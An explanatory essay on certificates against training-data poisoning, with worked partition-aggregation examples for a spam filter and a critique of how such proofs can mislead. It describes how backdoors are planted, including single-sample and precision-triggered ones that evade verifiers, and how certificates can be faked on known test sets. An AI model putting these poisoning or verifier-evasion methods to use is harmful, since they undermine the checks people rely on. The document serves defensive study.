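# Do narrow data-poisoning certificates give real assurance or false confidence?

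## What a poisoning certificate promises

A poisoning certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model would give the same output even if an attacker had altered up to a stated amount of its training data. Researchers disagree about how reassuring such a proof should be. Some value it because no attack within the stated limits can break it, however clever. Others object that the limits are tight, and worry that people who hear the word "certified" will stop guarding against everything beyond them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suspect that today's guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security", especially to users who do not follow the technical caveats. They mostly had in mind certificates that cover changes to a finished model's input, but proofs about training data use the same vocabulary and raise the same worry.

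### Attacks on a spam filter

Data poisoning is altering a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An email provider's spam filter, for example, learns from messages that users have marked as spam or not spam, and anyone with an account can mark messages. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, and that a more focused attack could stop a chosen victim from receiving particular emails.

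A spammer can also alter the message instead of the training data. Bursztein describes one who noticed that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He added an invisible first copy containing the names of reputable web domains, hoping that the filter would process them. Altering an input to an already trained model to change its output is called an evasion attack.

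A backdoor combines the two. Suppose the spammers get a few hundred messages containing some odd phrase into the training data, all labelled "not spam". The filter still works normally on messages without the phrase, but lets through any later message that contains it. The phrase is the trigger, and the backdoor is the hidden behaviour, planted in training, that the trigger activates. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

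Proving anything about these attacks requires a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. Researchers tend to assume the attacker knows a lot. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume full knowledge of the learning algorithm and the clean data, because they consider relying on secrecy poor security practice. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, the dataset, the order of training and the settings. The restrictions are almost entirely on what the attacker can change.

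### Why researchers wanted a proof

Researchers usually evaluate a defence by poisoning a clean dataset in every way they can think of and checking whether the defence holds. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against known attacks is no reason to conclude that the next one will fail.

The history of evasion attacks supports them. Cullen and colleagues recount how defenders responded to an early, single-step method of fooling image classifiers by training the classifiers on the deceptive examples. Attackers then moved to multi-step methods, defenders countered with defensive distillation, and attackers broke that too. In 2025, NIST still described many mitigations as empirical, meaning that engineers adopt them because they appear to work and a new technique may defeat them.

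A certificate gives a bound that holds for every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has invented yet, rather than just results for the attacks someone has tried. The drawback is that the defender usually has to build the whole training procedure around the proof.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call voting the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. Partition aggregation, one large branch of voting, trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes their majority vote. The standard version comes from Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020).

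The defender picks a number of parts, *k*, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any training sample into a whole number. (For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.) The remainder when that number is divided by *k* decides which part the sample joins. The defender then trains one model on each part, using only that part's data. For each new input, every model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes becomes the output. In a tie, the class with the lower class number wins.

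The method is secure because the hash assigns each sample to a part using that sample alone. Inserting or deleting a sample therefore changes only one part. The models trained on the other parts stay the same and vote the same way, so one insertion or deletion can alter at most one vote. If the defender instead assigned samples by their position in the file, an attacker could insert one sample at the top, push every later sample into a different part, and disturb all *k* models.

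This argument requires identical data to produce an identical model. Neural-network training does not guarantee that by default, because the result depends on the order of the samples and on random numbers. Levine and Feizi sorted the samples in each part before training and used a fixed random seed. They also corrected the network code they borrowed, which scaled images by constants computed from the entire training set. With those shared constants, a single poisoned image could have slightly changed every model in the ensemble, and the one-vote argument would have failed.

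Their Theorem 1 turns the argument into a number. Let *V* be the votes for the winning class. Add one vote to every rival class whose number is smaller than the winner's, because such a class would win a tie, and let *R* be the largest rival total after that adjustment. The output then stays the same for every training set that differs from the one in hand by no more than this many insertions and deletions, rounding down:

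(*V* − *R*) / 2

The division by two is there because a corrupted model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result, stated with its unit, is the certified budget, the largest change to the training data that a certificate covers.

For example, if there are 250 parts and 160 models vote for class 3 on some input, 70 for class 7 and 20 for class 1, then *V* is 160. Class 7 gets no extra vote because its label is higher than 3. Class 1 gets one but reaches only 21. So *R* is 70, and the certified budget is (160 − 70)/2 = 45 insertions or deletions.

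| Insertions or deletions | Fewest votes left for class 3 | Most votes possible for class 7 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 70 | Class 3 |
| 45 | 115 | 115 | Class 3, by the tie rule |
| 46 | 114 | 116 | Theorem no longer applies |

The tie rule changes this budget by one. If class 7 had won with 160 votes and class 3 had come second with 70, a tie would have gone to the attacker and the budget would have been 44. Ghitu and Wicker use a condition that ignores the tie rule (the winner must lead by at least twice the number of changes, plus one), and it gives 44 in both cases.

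The last row of the table is a theoretical worst case. For class 7 to win after 46 changes, the changed samples would have to fall into 46 different parts. At least 45 of the models trained on those parts would have to switch from class 3 to class 7, which only produces the tie at 115, and the remaining model would have to break the tie by taking one more vote from class 3 or giving one more to class 7. An attacker who knows the hash function can control which parts the samples fall into, but making the models switch may be much harder. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so each of 250 parts would hold about 200 of them, and one bad image among 200 may well fail to change the vote. The theorem assumes, as Ghitu and Wicker spell out, that a single changed point lets the attacker set that part's vote at will. The proof therefore shows only that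 changing this output takes more than 45 samples, and the true number could be 46 or 400.

A method is sound if it never certifies something false under its own assumptions. A sound method can still fail to certify many true things, as it may here at 46. Soundness is also easy to lose, as Ghitu and Wicker show with a language model that writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Counting votes for the tenth token takes the first nine as given. If an attacker poisons the data so that the third token changes, that assumption fails and the certificate for the tenth is no longer valid. Much of their paper is about fixing this problem.

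An edited sample counts as two changes, because altering its pixels or label amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, and the two versions may belong to different parts. A budget of 45 therefore covers 22 edited samples.

The defender also cannot get an arbitrarily large budget by adding models. The winner's lead cannot exceed the number of votes, so the budget cannot exceed *k*/2, which is 125 for 250 parts. More parts raise this ceiling but leave each model with less training data. Without any attack, Levine and Feizi's voting classifier got 70% of CIFAR-10 test images right with 50 parts and 56% with 250.

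Ghitu and Wicker stress that the theorem does not require a clean training set. The distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so if someone has already slipped 45 bad samples into the data, the clean dataset that the defender never saw is also within the budget. Training on it would have given the same output for this input.

### One prediction or the average, certain or nearly certain

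A certificate of this kind, called pointwise, covers a single prediction. Steinhardt and colleagues instead proved an approximate upper bound on a model's average loss over all test data, whatever points the attacker adds. The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to agree closely, and that the defender's removal of outliers does little damage to the clean data.

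Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains that a guarantee of average accuracy gives no way to tell whether a particular input will be misclassified, and that input may be all the attacker cares about. A spam filter could keep its guaranteed accuracy and still deliver every message from one group of spammers. A pointwise certificate covers a particular input, but it proves only that the output would not change, not that the output is right.

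Researchers summarise pointwise certificates over a test set by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified budget of at least a given size. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full budget to choose different poison for each test input. A real attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all of them, so the reported share is conservative.

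Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. Theorem 1 is deterministic, so it cannot be wrong if its assumptions hold. Other methods estimate a quantity by random sampling, and an unlucky draw can make them certify something false. Drawing more samples reduces that chance, but Rosenfeld points out that no finite number eliminates it. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which refines the voting scheme, makes the same distinction in earlier work and classes voting over fixed parts of the data as deterministic. A probabilistic certificate should be reported with both its failure rate and its budget.

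### Other routes to a certificate

Besides voting over fixed parts, certificates can use randomized smoothing or bound propagation. Randomized smoothing began as a defence against evasion, and Rosenfeld describes how to adapt it to poisoning. The adapted method adds random noise to the training set, for instance by flipping some labels, then averages the resulting predictions and derives the budget from the winner's margin. Bound propagation tracks the training run itself. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses it to compute bounds that contain every set of model parameters training could reach under any allowed poisoning. The method is sound, but its bounds may be too loose to certify some safe predictions.

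Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much any one person's data can change a computation's output. In the usual definition, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability that the output falls in any given set with one dataset is at most *e*^ε times the probability with the other, plus δ. When ε and δ are small, altering a few records cannot change these probabilities much. Early certificates based on differential privacy covered average accuracy, and Rose and Oprea trace how later work extended them to single predictions.

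### What makes a certificate narrow

Each of these proofs holds only under its threat model. A certificate has narrow scope when that threat model covers only a small part of what a real attacker could do. The scope can be narrow in what the attacker may change, how much of it they may change, or which inputs the proof holds for.

The changes an attacker may make vary more across certificates than the shared word "certified" suggests. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add training points but not modify existing ones, reasoning that modification would require breaking into the system first. Levine and Feizi allow insertions and deletions, and therefore edits. Rose and Oprea let the attacker rewrite training samples, their labels and the test input, but not insert or delete anything.

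A certificate can cover more changes to the training data if it assumes a more limited attacker. If the attacker can only change labels, every model can learn from all the images without their labels. The defender can also assign samples to parts without using their labels, so that a flipped label changes at most one vote, while an edited sample could change two. With both methods, Levine and Feizi raised what they could certify for half of the CIFAR-10 test images from nine insertions or deletions to 392 label flips. This does not make the second system forty times safer, because its certificate covers only label flips.

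Steinhardt and colleagues tested a defence on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. The defender discarded training points that lay too far from the centre of their class. If the defender knew the true centres, the test error could be certified at no more than 7%, even after an attacker added 30% poisoned data. But a real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, and when the attacker could shift the centres too, the error rose to 40%. The 7% bound was still correct, but it didn't cover this more realistic attacker.

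A limit on how much the attacker may change means little without its unit. The budget in the worked example is 45 if one counts insertions and 22 if one counts edited samples, and 45 would be 0.09% of a training set of 50,000. Other certificates limit the number of flipped labels, the percentage of the dataset changed, or the total distance that pixels move across all training images. Rose and Oprea split the budget into four limits: the number of corrupted training samples, how far each one's features may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. They note that existing certificates typically report a single number for one of these, although loosening one limit can affect how much the defence tolerates on another. They prefer to map all the combinations for which the proof holds.

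The budget of 45 applies only to the input on which the models split 160 to 70. Another input, on which they split 130 to 120, has a budget of 5 or 4, depending on the tie rule. Each input that someone has checked has its own certified budget, and no single budget covers the model as a whole.

Backdoors make this last restriction easy to misread. If a message contains the spammers' odd phrase and its voting certificate has a large enough budget, the certificate covers the poisoning that planted the backdoor. A filter trained on the clean data would have classified the same message, phrase included, the same way. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the message would get the same verdict without the phrase, because adding the phrase might change the verdict of even a clean filter.

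If an attacker can alter both the training data and the message, the proof must cover both changes at once. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) defines this guarantee as (*R*, ρ)-robustness, meaning that the output stays the same for every combination of a training set within distance *R* of the original and an input within distance ρ of the original. Setting *R* to zero gives a certificate against evasion, and setting ρ to zero gives a poisoning certificate of the kind Levine and Feizi prove.

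## Unchanged, correct and unattacked predictions

Suppose the spam filter delivers a message and shows a certified budget of 45 beside its verdict. The certificate proves that up to 45 insertions or deletions in the training data could not have changed the verdict. This can be true even when the message is harmful or someone has already tampered with the data, though a user might think the certificate rules out both.

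Researchers sometimes describe unchanged predictions as correct. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) presents randomized smoothing as a guarantee that a classifier will label an attacked input correctly with high probability. That is true only if the classifier labelled the original input correctly.

### Wrong answers with certificates

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, separate unchanged predictions from correct ones in their definition. Their certifying model outputs a label and a number, and an attacker needs a budget of at least that number to change the label, whether or not the label is correct. They also considered a weaker definition, in which the number has to be accurate only when the label is correct. But a model usually cannot verify that its label is correct, and they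 note that known methods already meet the stronger definition.

It is easy to build a model with perfect certificates and poor answers. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". Poisoning can't change its output, so its predictions can be certified against an unlimited poisoning budget, but as a spam filter it would let all spam through.

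Real systems can also have large budgets and make frequent mistakes. Ghitu and Wicker trained an ensemble to choose which software tool an assistant should call. It picked the correct tool 67% of the time, with a median budget of 249 out of a possible 250. Their certificate guarantees that an attacker within the budget cannot induce any valid call other than the chosen one. When the ensemble chooses wrongly, the certificate therefore rules out the correct call.

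Certified accuracy avoids this problem in experiments, where researchers know the correct labels. A new email has no known label, so the user sees only the certified budget.

Balcan and colleagues show how to certify correctness too, under the further assumption that the defender knows a class of rules containing a perfect one. If an attacker has corrupted at most 3% of the training samples, the perfect rule disagrees with at most 3% of them, because it labels every clean sample correctly. The defender collects every rule in the class that disagrees with at most 3% of the samples, and the perfect rule must be among them. If all the collected rules give a new input the same label, that label is correct. If they differ, the method gives no guarantee for that input at that level of corruption.

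The assumption that a perfect rule exists is hard to defend for a spam filter, since people disagree about what counts as spam. Balcan and colleagues extend their results to cases where no perfect rule exists, but the guarantee is then weaker, because the attacker can cause a mistake on inputs that every low-error rule in the class also gets wrong.

### Reading the theorem in both directions

Levine and Feizi's theorem works in both directions, so a budget computed from poisoned data also covers the clean data that nobody kept, provided the two are close enough. The defender therefore has to believe that any attack was small, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the certificate, for example from a log of how many messages each account has marked.

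The two-way reading also depends on which changes the certificate allows. Gao and colleagues define separate classes of attacker who can only add samples, only remove them, or replace them. A certificate against additions covers every dataset made by adding samples to the current one, so it protects against poison added later. If the current dataset already contains added poison, the clean dataset is the current one with some samples removed, so the defender needs a certificate against removals.

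Rose and Oprea's certificate has a similar limitation. It allows only replacements, so it covers the clean dataset only if that dataset has the same number of samples as the one we have. If the spammers added their messages to the honest ones, the clean dataset is smaller and the certificate does not cover it. Levine and Feizi avoid both problems by counting insertions and deletions together.

### A poisoned answer with a budget of 75

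An attack larger than the budget can produce a wrong answer with a large certificate. Suppose an ensemble of 250 models classifies messages by vote, with ties going to "not spam". With clean data, all 250 models call a message spam. The attacker then places one poisoned sample in each of 200 parts of the data, and each sample makes that part's model vote "not spam". The message is now classified as "not spam" by 200 votes to 50, with a certified budget of (200 − 50)/2 = 75.

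The theorem still holds because it covers only training sets within 75 insertions or deletions of the poisoned one, and the clean set is 200 deletions away.

The budget depends on how many models the attacker captures:

| Models captured | Votes for "spam" | Votes for "not spam" | Output | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0 | Spam | 124 |
| 60 | 190 | 60 | Spam | 64 |
| 124 | 126 | 124 | Spam | 0 |
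| 125 | 125 | 125 | Not spam, by the tie rule | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | Not spam | 75 |
| 250 | 0 | 250 | Not spam | 125 |

A large budget is not evidence that the data are clean, because the budget shrinks as the attacker gets closer to changing the verdict, then grows again as the attacker captures more models than necessary. With 60 captured models, the user sees the right answer and a budget of 64, but with 200, the user sees the wrong answer and a budget of 75, which looks safer.

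A certificate computed on poisoned data still sets a minimum size for a successful attack. Suppose an attacker makes 200 changes to a training set and flips a prediction from "spam" to "not spam". Every training set within 124 changes of the clean one gives "spam", and every set within 75 changes of the poisoned one gives "not spam". No training set can give both, so the clean and poisoned sets must be at least 124 + 75 + 1 = 200 changes apart, exactly as many as the attacker made. A defender who knows only the budget of 75 can conclude that either the clean data would have given the same answer or the attacker made at least 76 changes.

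To reach 200 different parts with 200 samples, an attacker must predict the hash function. With Levine and Feizi's pixel-sum rule this is easy, because brightening a pixel slightly moves the image to another part. An attacker who placed samples blindly would need about 400 on average to reach 200 parts.

The example also keeps the theorem's worst-case assumption that one sample captures a model. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives proofs of single-sample attacks on linear models and a common type of neural network, but finds only a few earlier papers on planting a backdoor with a single sample. If capturing a model took three samples, the attacker would need 600 samples, but the user would still see a budget of 75 beside the wrong answer.

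### What carries over from evasion attacks

Cullen and colleagues make the same point about evasion in their Theorem 1. A certificate may be for the right class or a wrong one, so it does not show whether someone has attacked the input. An attacker who alters a picture of a cat until the model confidently classifies it as a dog may get a certificate for "dog". The certified distance then describes how far the altered picture is from a change of label, possibly back to "cat".

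Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. With two classes, the usual randomized smoothing formula would give every input the same certified distance, about two-thirds of the noise's standard deviation, even though the classifier is usually wrong.

Cullen and colleagues wrote their definitions for evasion, but the core of the theorem carries over to poisoning if we replace the input with the training set, and the distance between inputs with the number of insertions and deletions. The 200-model attack then gives an example of a certificate for a wrong class, and the model that always answers "negative" corresponds to their constant classifier.

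Their main caveat also applies here. If the attacker is known to have stayed within the certified distance, the prediction is the one the model would have made without the attack, though it may still be wrong. This is in tension with their claim that the only reliable, actionable information a certification technique currently gives is the absence of a certificate. A defender with good reason to think that spammers controlled fewer than 75 samples can use a certified budget of 75 to conclude that poisoning did not change this verdict, but still doesn't know whether anyone tried.

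Other parts of the argument depend on a feature of evasion, which is that the attacker changes the input. A large enough change to a picture of a cat can turn it into a picture of a dog, so the model may be right to change its answer, and the certified distance may reflect a real boundary between cats and dogs. Poisoning a spam filter's training data doesn't change the message being classified, so if the message is spam, "not spam" is still the wrong verdict.

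Evasion also happens one input at a time, whereas all of a model's predictions depend on the same training data. Every poisoning certificate for that model therefore relies on the same estimate of how much an attacker changed. If the defender assumes at most 40 changes and the true number is 200, every prediction certified for 40 to 199 changes loses its protection at once.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them which alterations would fail. This matters less for poisoning, because the attacker has to act before training and, under the usual threat model, already knows enough about the data and the training method to compute the votes themselves.

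Inspecting the finished model may not reveal an attack either. Earlier work proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor so well hidden that no efficient test distinguishes the model from an honestly trained one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. For example, if the true answer is a linear function of the input, the answer for *x* equals the answer for *x* + *r* minus the answer for *r*, for any *r*. The defender can pick *r* at random and query the model only on *x* + *r* and *r*, so the model never receives *x* or any trigger in it. This approach requires the true answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and whether a message is spam has no obvious structure of that kind.

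### Stability and validity in generated text

For a spam filter with two classes, preventing any change to a "spam" verdict is the same as preventing the message from getting through. But most changes to the wording of a written answer do no harm, so Ghitu and Wicker define two properties. An answer is stable if no poisoning within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such poisoning can make the model produce an output from a set designated as harmful.

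They illustrate the difference with cleaning advice. One answer begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water. Another begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. Changing the first word from "You" to "To" breaks stability but is harmless in itself, because the danger comes from the later word "ammonia".

To check validity, the defender writes the harmful sentence in advance. At each position, the model receives the user's question and the harmful sentence up to that point, and the defender computes how much poisoning it would take to make the next harmful token win the vote. The model cannot write the sentence if it contains any token that the attacker cannot induce.

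The two budgets can differ greatly. Suppose that after "mix bleach with", 110 of 250 models vote for "water", 100 for "cold", 40 for "a" and none for "ammonia". An attacker who captures five or six models can replace "water" with "cold", so the word is barely stable. For "ammonia" to win, the attacker must move votes to it from both leading words until neither is ahead. Those two words have 210 votes in total, and splitting them evenly among the three words gives each 70, so the attacker must capture at least 70 models.

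Ghitu and Wicker argue that validity often matters more for generated text, and for cleaning advice it is surely closer to what a user wants. Stability matters more when every detail counts. Their example is a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulphate and heat the solution to 60°C, where changing one digit or letter could ruin the experiment. A payment instruction would be similar.

Validity certificates also exclude some bad answers that stability certificates would preserve. If an unpoisoned model already recommends ammonia, a stability certificate shows only that the advice is hard to change. The defender could not obtain a validity certificate against a sentence the model already writes, because the certificate covers the original dataset as well as the altered ones. But it covers only the harmful outputs on the list. "Add ammonia to the bleach" is a different string of tokens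 from "mix bleach with ammonia", so the defender would have to certify against it separately. Ruling out one dangerous recipe also does not show that the remaining advice is good.

### Poisoning a model's evasion certificates

A certificate against evasion does not protect the training data. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on small image classifiers in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* They first tried a poisoning attack designed for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it cut an ordinary model's accuracy on the targeted class from 93% to below 1%. Training on noisy images is the basic way to prepare a classifier for randomized smoothing, and the attack cut the accuracy of a model trained that way only from 89% to 88%. This result alone could wrongly suggest that training for certified robustness also protects against poisoning.

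They then designed an attack on this kind of training. It made imperceptible changes to training images of one class, without changing the labels, to minimize the trained model's certified distances for that class. For CIFAR-10 ships, the average certified distance fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships that the model classified correctly with a certificate fell from 86% to 27%. Two more elaborate training methods were less affected, but their averages still fell from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27.

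The smaller certificates were accurate because poisoning had moved the model's decision boundary closer to the ships. The average change needed to fool the model in a direct attack fell from 1.75 to 0.13. A defender who computed certified distances for the deployed model would have seen the drop but might not have guessed its cause. Someone relying on distances published for the same method on clean data would have expected almost nine times the protection the model had.

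## The argument that a certificate is a dependable floor

Supporters of certificates can accept that a certified answer may be wrong and still claim that the proof gives a floor, a minimum level of protection that holds whatever attack someone tries within the threat model. The argument has five premises:

1. The theorem behind the certificate is valid.
2. The system that runs is the system the theorem describes.
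3. The attacker's changes lie inside the threat model.
4. The certified budget is large enough to matter.
5. Adopting the defence does not weaken other protections.

If all five are true, the system is safer than it would be without the defence, whatever attack anyone invents later.

The partition aggregation theorem is hard to dispute. Levine and Feizi's proof is about a page long and consists mostly of counting votes. It treats each model as a black box that turns data into a vote, so it works for any deterministic training method and any choice of poison. Most of the doubt concerns the argument's other premises.

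### What a proof settles

The best reason to want a floor is that the defender no longer has to guess what future attackers will think of. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, say that training the model on deceptive inputs is the only kind of defence without a proof that seems to work against evasion, and that many versions of it turned out much weaker than researchers first thought. A sound certificate can't turn out weaker than claimed as long as attackers stay within its budget.

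A defender can sometimes measure how much more damage new attacks could do. Steinhardt and colleagues' method produces both an upper bound on the damage and an actual attack meant to reach it. In their test on handwritten 1s and 7s with known class centres, the bound was 7%, and none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%. If the bound's assumptions hold, no attack invented later can push it above 7%. The method can also show that a dataset is vulnerable. On a collection of film reviews, the attack raised the error from 12% to 23% by adding only 3% poisoned data, although the defender again knew the true centres.

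A proof also rests on stated assumptions that an engineer can check one at a time. If a defence has only survived every attack so far, nobody can list the conditions under which it will keep working. With partition aggregation, an engineer can read the hash function and confirm that it depends only on the sample. She can then add one sample to the data, retrain all 250 models and compare them with the old ones. At least 249 should be identical to the last digit. This test would have exposed the shared scaling constants that Levine and Feizi found in the code they borrowed.

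### From the theorem to the running system

Some of the theorem's conditions are harder to meet for a spam filter than for a collection of photographs. Levine and Feizi's certificate against label flips assumes that no sample appears twice with different labels. But thousands of people may receive the same email, and some will mark it as spam while others don't. Levine and Feizi propose storing each distinct sample once with its set of labels and counting any change to that set as one flip. Their code only checks that there are no repeats, so a team building a spam filter would have to write the fix itself.

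Identical data must also produce an identical model, and a fixed random seed may not be enough to ensure this. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). The random seed doesn't control the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software libraries and even the number of inputs processed together, and which can vary from run to run in a parallel computation.

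If two training runs on the same part can give slightly different models, a model that the attacker never touched might vote differently after retraining, which breaks the theorem as Levine and Feizi state it. A weaker version arguably still holds. If the attacker has no influence over the order of additions, we can treat that order as fixed, and the untouched models would have come out the same with or without the poison. The certificate then covers the training run that actually took place, though an auditor who retrains the models to check the vote count may still get a different count. The weaker version also fails if the parts share something that an attacker can affect, for example if the defender trains many parts together and the size of one part changes the order of additions in another.

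The last step of partition aggregation is much safer. The defender counts votes, subtracts, halves and rounds down, all with whole numbers, so rounding errors cannot inflate the budget. The theorem also applies to whatever deterministic function the computer actually calculates, so it does not rely on a network with unlimited precision.

### Rounding errors that broke certificates

Many certificates against evasion do rely on such an idealised network, and researchers have broken several of them. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) altered images of handwritten digits in tiny steps until a neural network classified them differently. They then used a verifier, a program that proves robustness, to try to certify the original image up to exactly that distance. A sound verifier should never certify it, because the network already classifies an image at that distance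 differently. For an ordinarily trained network, a verifier built on an optimisation solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. Another verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a much smaller network. Attacks on randomized smoothing succeeded up to 21% of the time, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%.

These figures overstate the practical danger. The certified distance for one image was wrong only in the 13th decimal place, and an attacker gains little from a margin that small. The success rate also depends on how one measures the size of the alteration, because that calculation involves rounding too. When Jin and colleagues measured it with ordinary arithmetic, attacks on simple linear classifiers succeeded on up to 23% of images. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the size, the highest rate was 0.16%, and 34 of the 45 classifiers had no successful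 attacks. They attacked the neural networks only with the more lenient measure.

The reliable fix for rounding error in a certified distance is interval arithmetic. It carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation so that the true value always lies between them, and the defender reports the lower limit. When Jin and colleagues used this method, their attacks on randomly generated linear classifiers stopped working entirely. Subtracting a small safety margin from every certified distance isn't enough, because the error can be large. In a linear classifier that Jin and colleagues built with very large and very small numbers, it reached about 1,000.

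Larger failures are possible if the person who builds the model is dishonest. Szász and colleagues used small sums like the one above to insert backdoors into a digit classifier's weights that are triggered by the environment in which the network runs. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten set-ups of well-known verifiers that they tried missed the backdoor triggered by precision. All ten also missed the hardest of three backdoors triggered by the order of additions, though that one did not activate in any of the eight environments they tested.

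Voráček and Hein built a similar counterexample for randomized smoothing. The method adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. If the most common answer has a share of at least *p*, the certified distance is σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Their classifier takes a single number and checks whether a computer could have produced it by adding noise to 210/255. It subtracts 210/255, adds it back and checks whether rounding has changed the number. Noisy copies of 210/255 passed every time, so with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples the certified distance was 1.26. But only 46% of noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier gives 0 the opposite label, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and therefore within the certified distance.

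Drawing more samples would only have increased the false distance, so this was not an unlucky draw within the failure probability. Smoothing works because noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap, so answers for one input carry information about the other. After rounding, the copies may hardly overlap. For a typical small colour photograph, Voráček and Hein found a neighbour, with no colour value changed by more than 2/255, such that at most about one noisy copy in five million could have come from both images. They warn that a company could exploit this to get fake certificates on a known test set, much as car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.

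An honest builder can avoid this problem with little extra computation. Voráček and Hein sample the noise as whole numbers and compute the probabilities with extra precision, so the only remaining assumption is access to a fair coin. This raised certification time from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image when the defender reused the same noise for every image. On ordinary classifiers, the share of images certified at each distance differed from the usual method's by at most 0.4 percentage points. The older certificates were therefore probably close to right for honestly built models, though Voráček and Hein note that failing to find a counterexample does not prove this.

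None of these papers attacks a certificate against poisoning, but some poisoning certificates are also vulnerable to rounding errors. Bound propagation through a whole training run involves far more arithmetic than checking a finished network, and every step needs safe rounding. Certificates based on differential privacy depend on random noise, and Mironov showed in 2012, as Voráček and Hein recount, that the last digits of such noise can undermine a privacy guarantee. Smoothing that flips labels at random largely avoids the problem, because flipping a label involves no rounding.

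A smoothing certificate also has a failure probability, even when the arithmetic is perfect. At 0.1% per certificate, up to ten in every 10,000 would be false on average. Voráček and Hein point out that these failures are not independent if the noise is reused. The same problem arises when a defender against poisoning trains one set of models on noisy data and uses it for every prediction, so one unlucky draw could produce many false certificates at once.

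### Bugs in verified software

Software engineers have also relied on mathematical proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results, and some invalidated the proven guarantees. All 16 occurred because assumptions that the verified components relied on did not hold.

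Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted the abstract of a paper by Fonseca and colleagues to a mailing list on system safety. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, thought that the abstract alone might mislead and quoted more of the paper. The bugs in the verified systems were in the specification, in the layer that connects the verified code to the rest of the machine, and in auxiliary tools. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, whereas unverified systems had known bugs. Jones objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. That objection applies equally to certified defences, since a team that trains 250 models could have spent the effort on screening the data.

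Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, have a similar record. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. But CompCert's faults lay outside the middle end, the stage between reading the source code and producing machine code, where they found bugs in every other compiler. They call this striking in a passage quoted by the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

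Both studies support the idea that a proof gives real protection, since long, determined searches failed to break the proven parts. They also show that a system with a proof at its core can still crash or give wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in the specification, the connecting layer and the tools. In a certified classifier, these correspond to the threat model, the code that loads and hashes the data, and tools such as the machine-learning library. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, which is also true of threat models.

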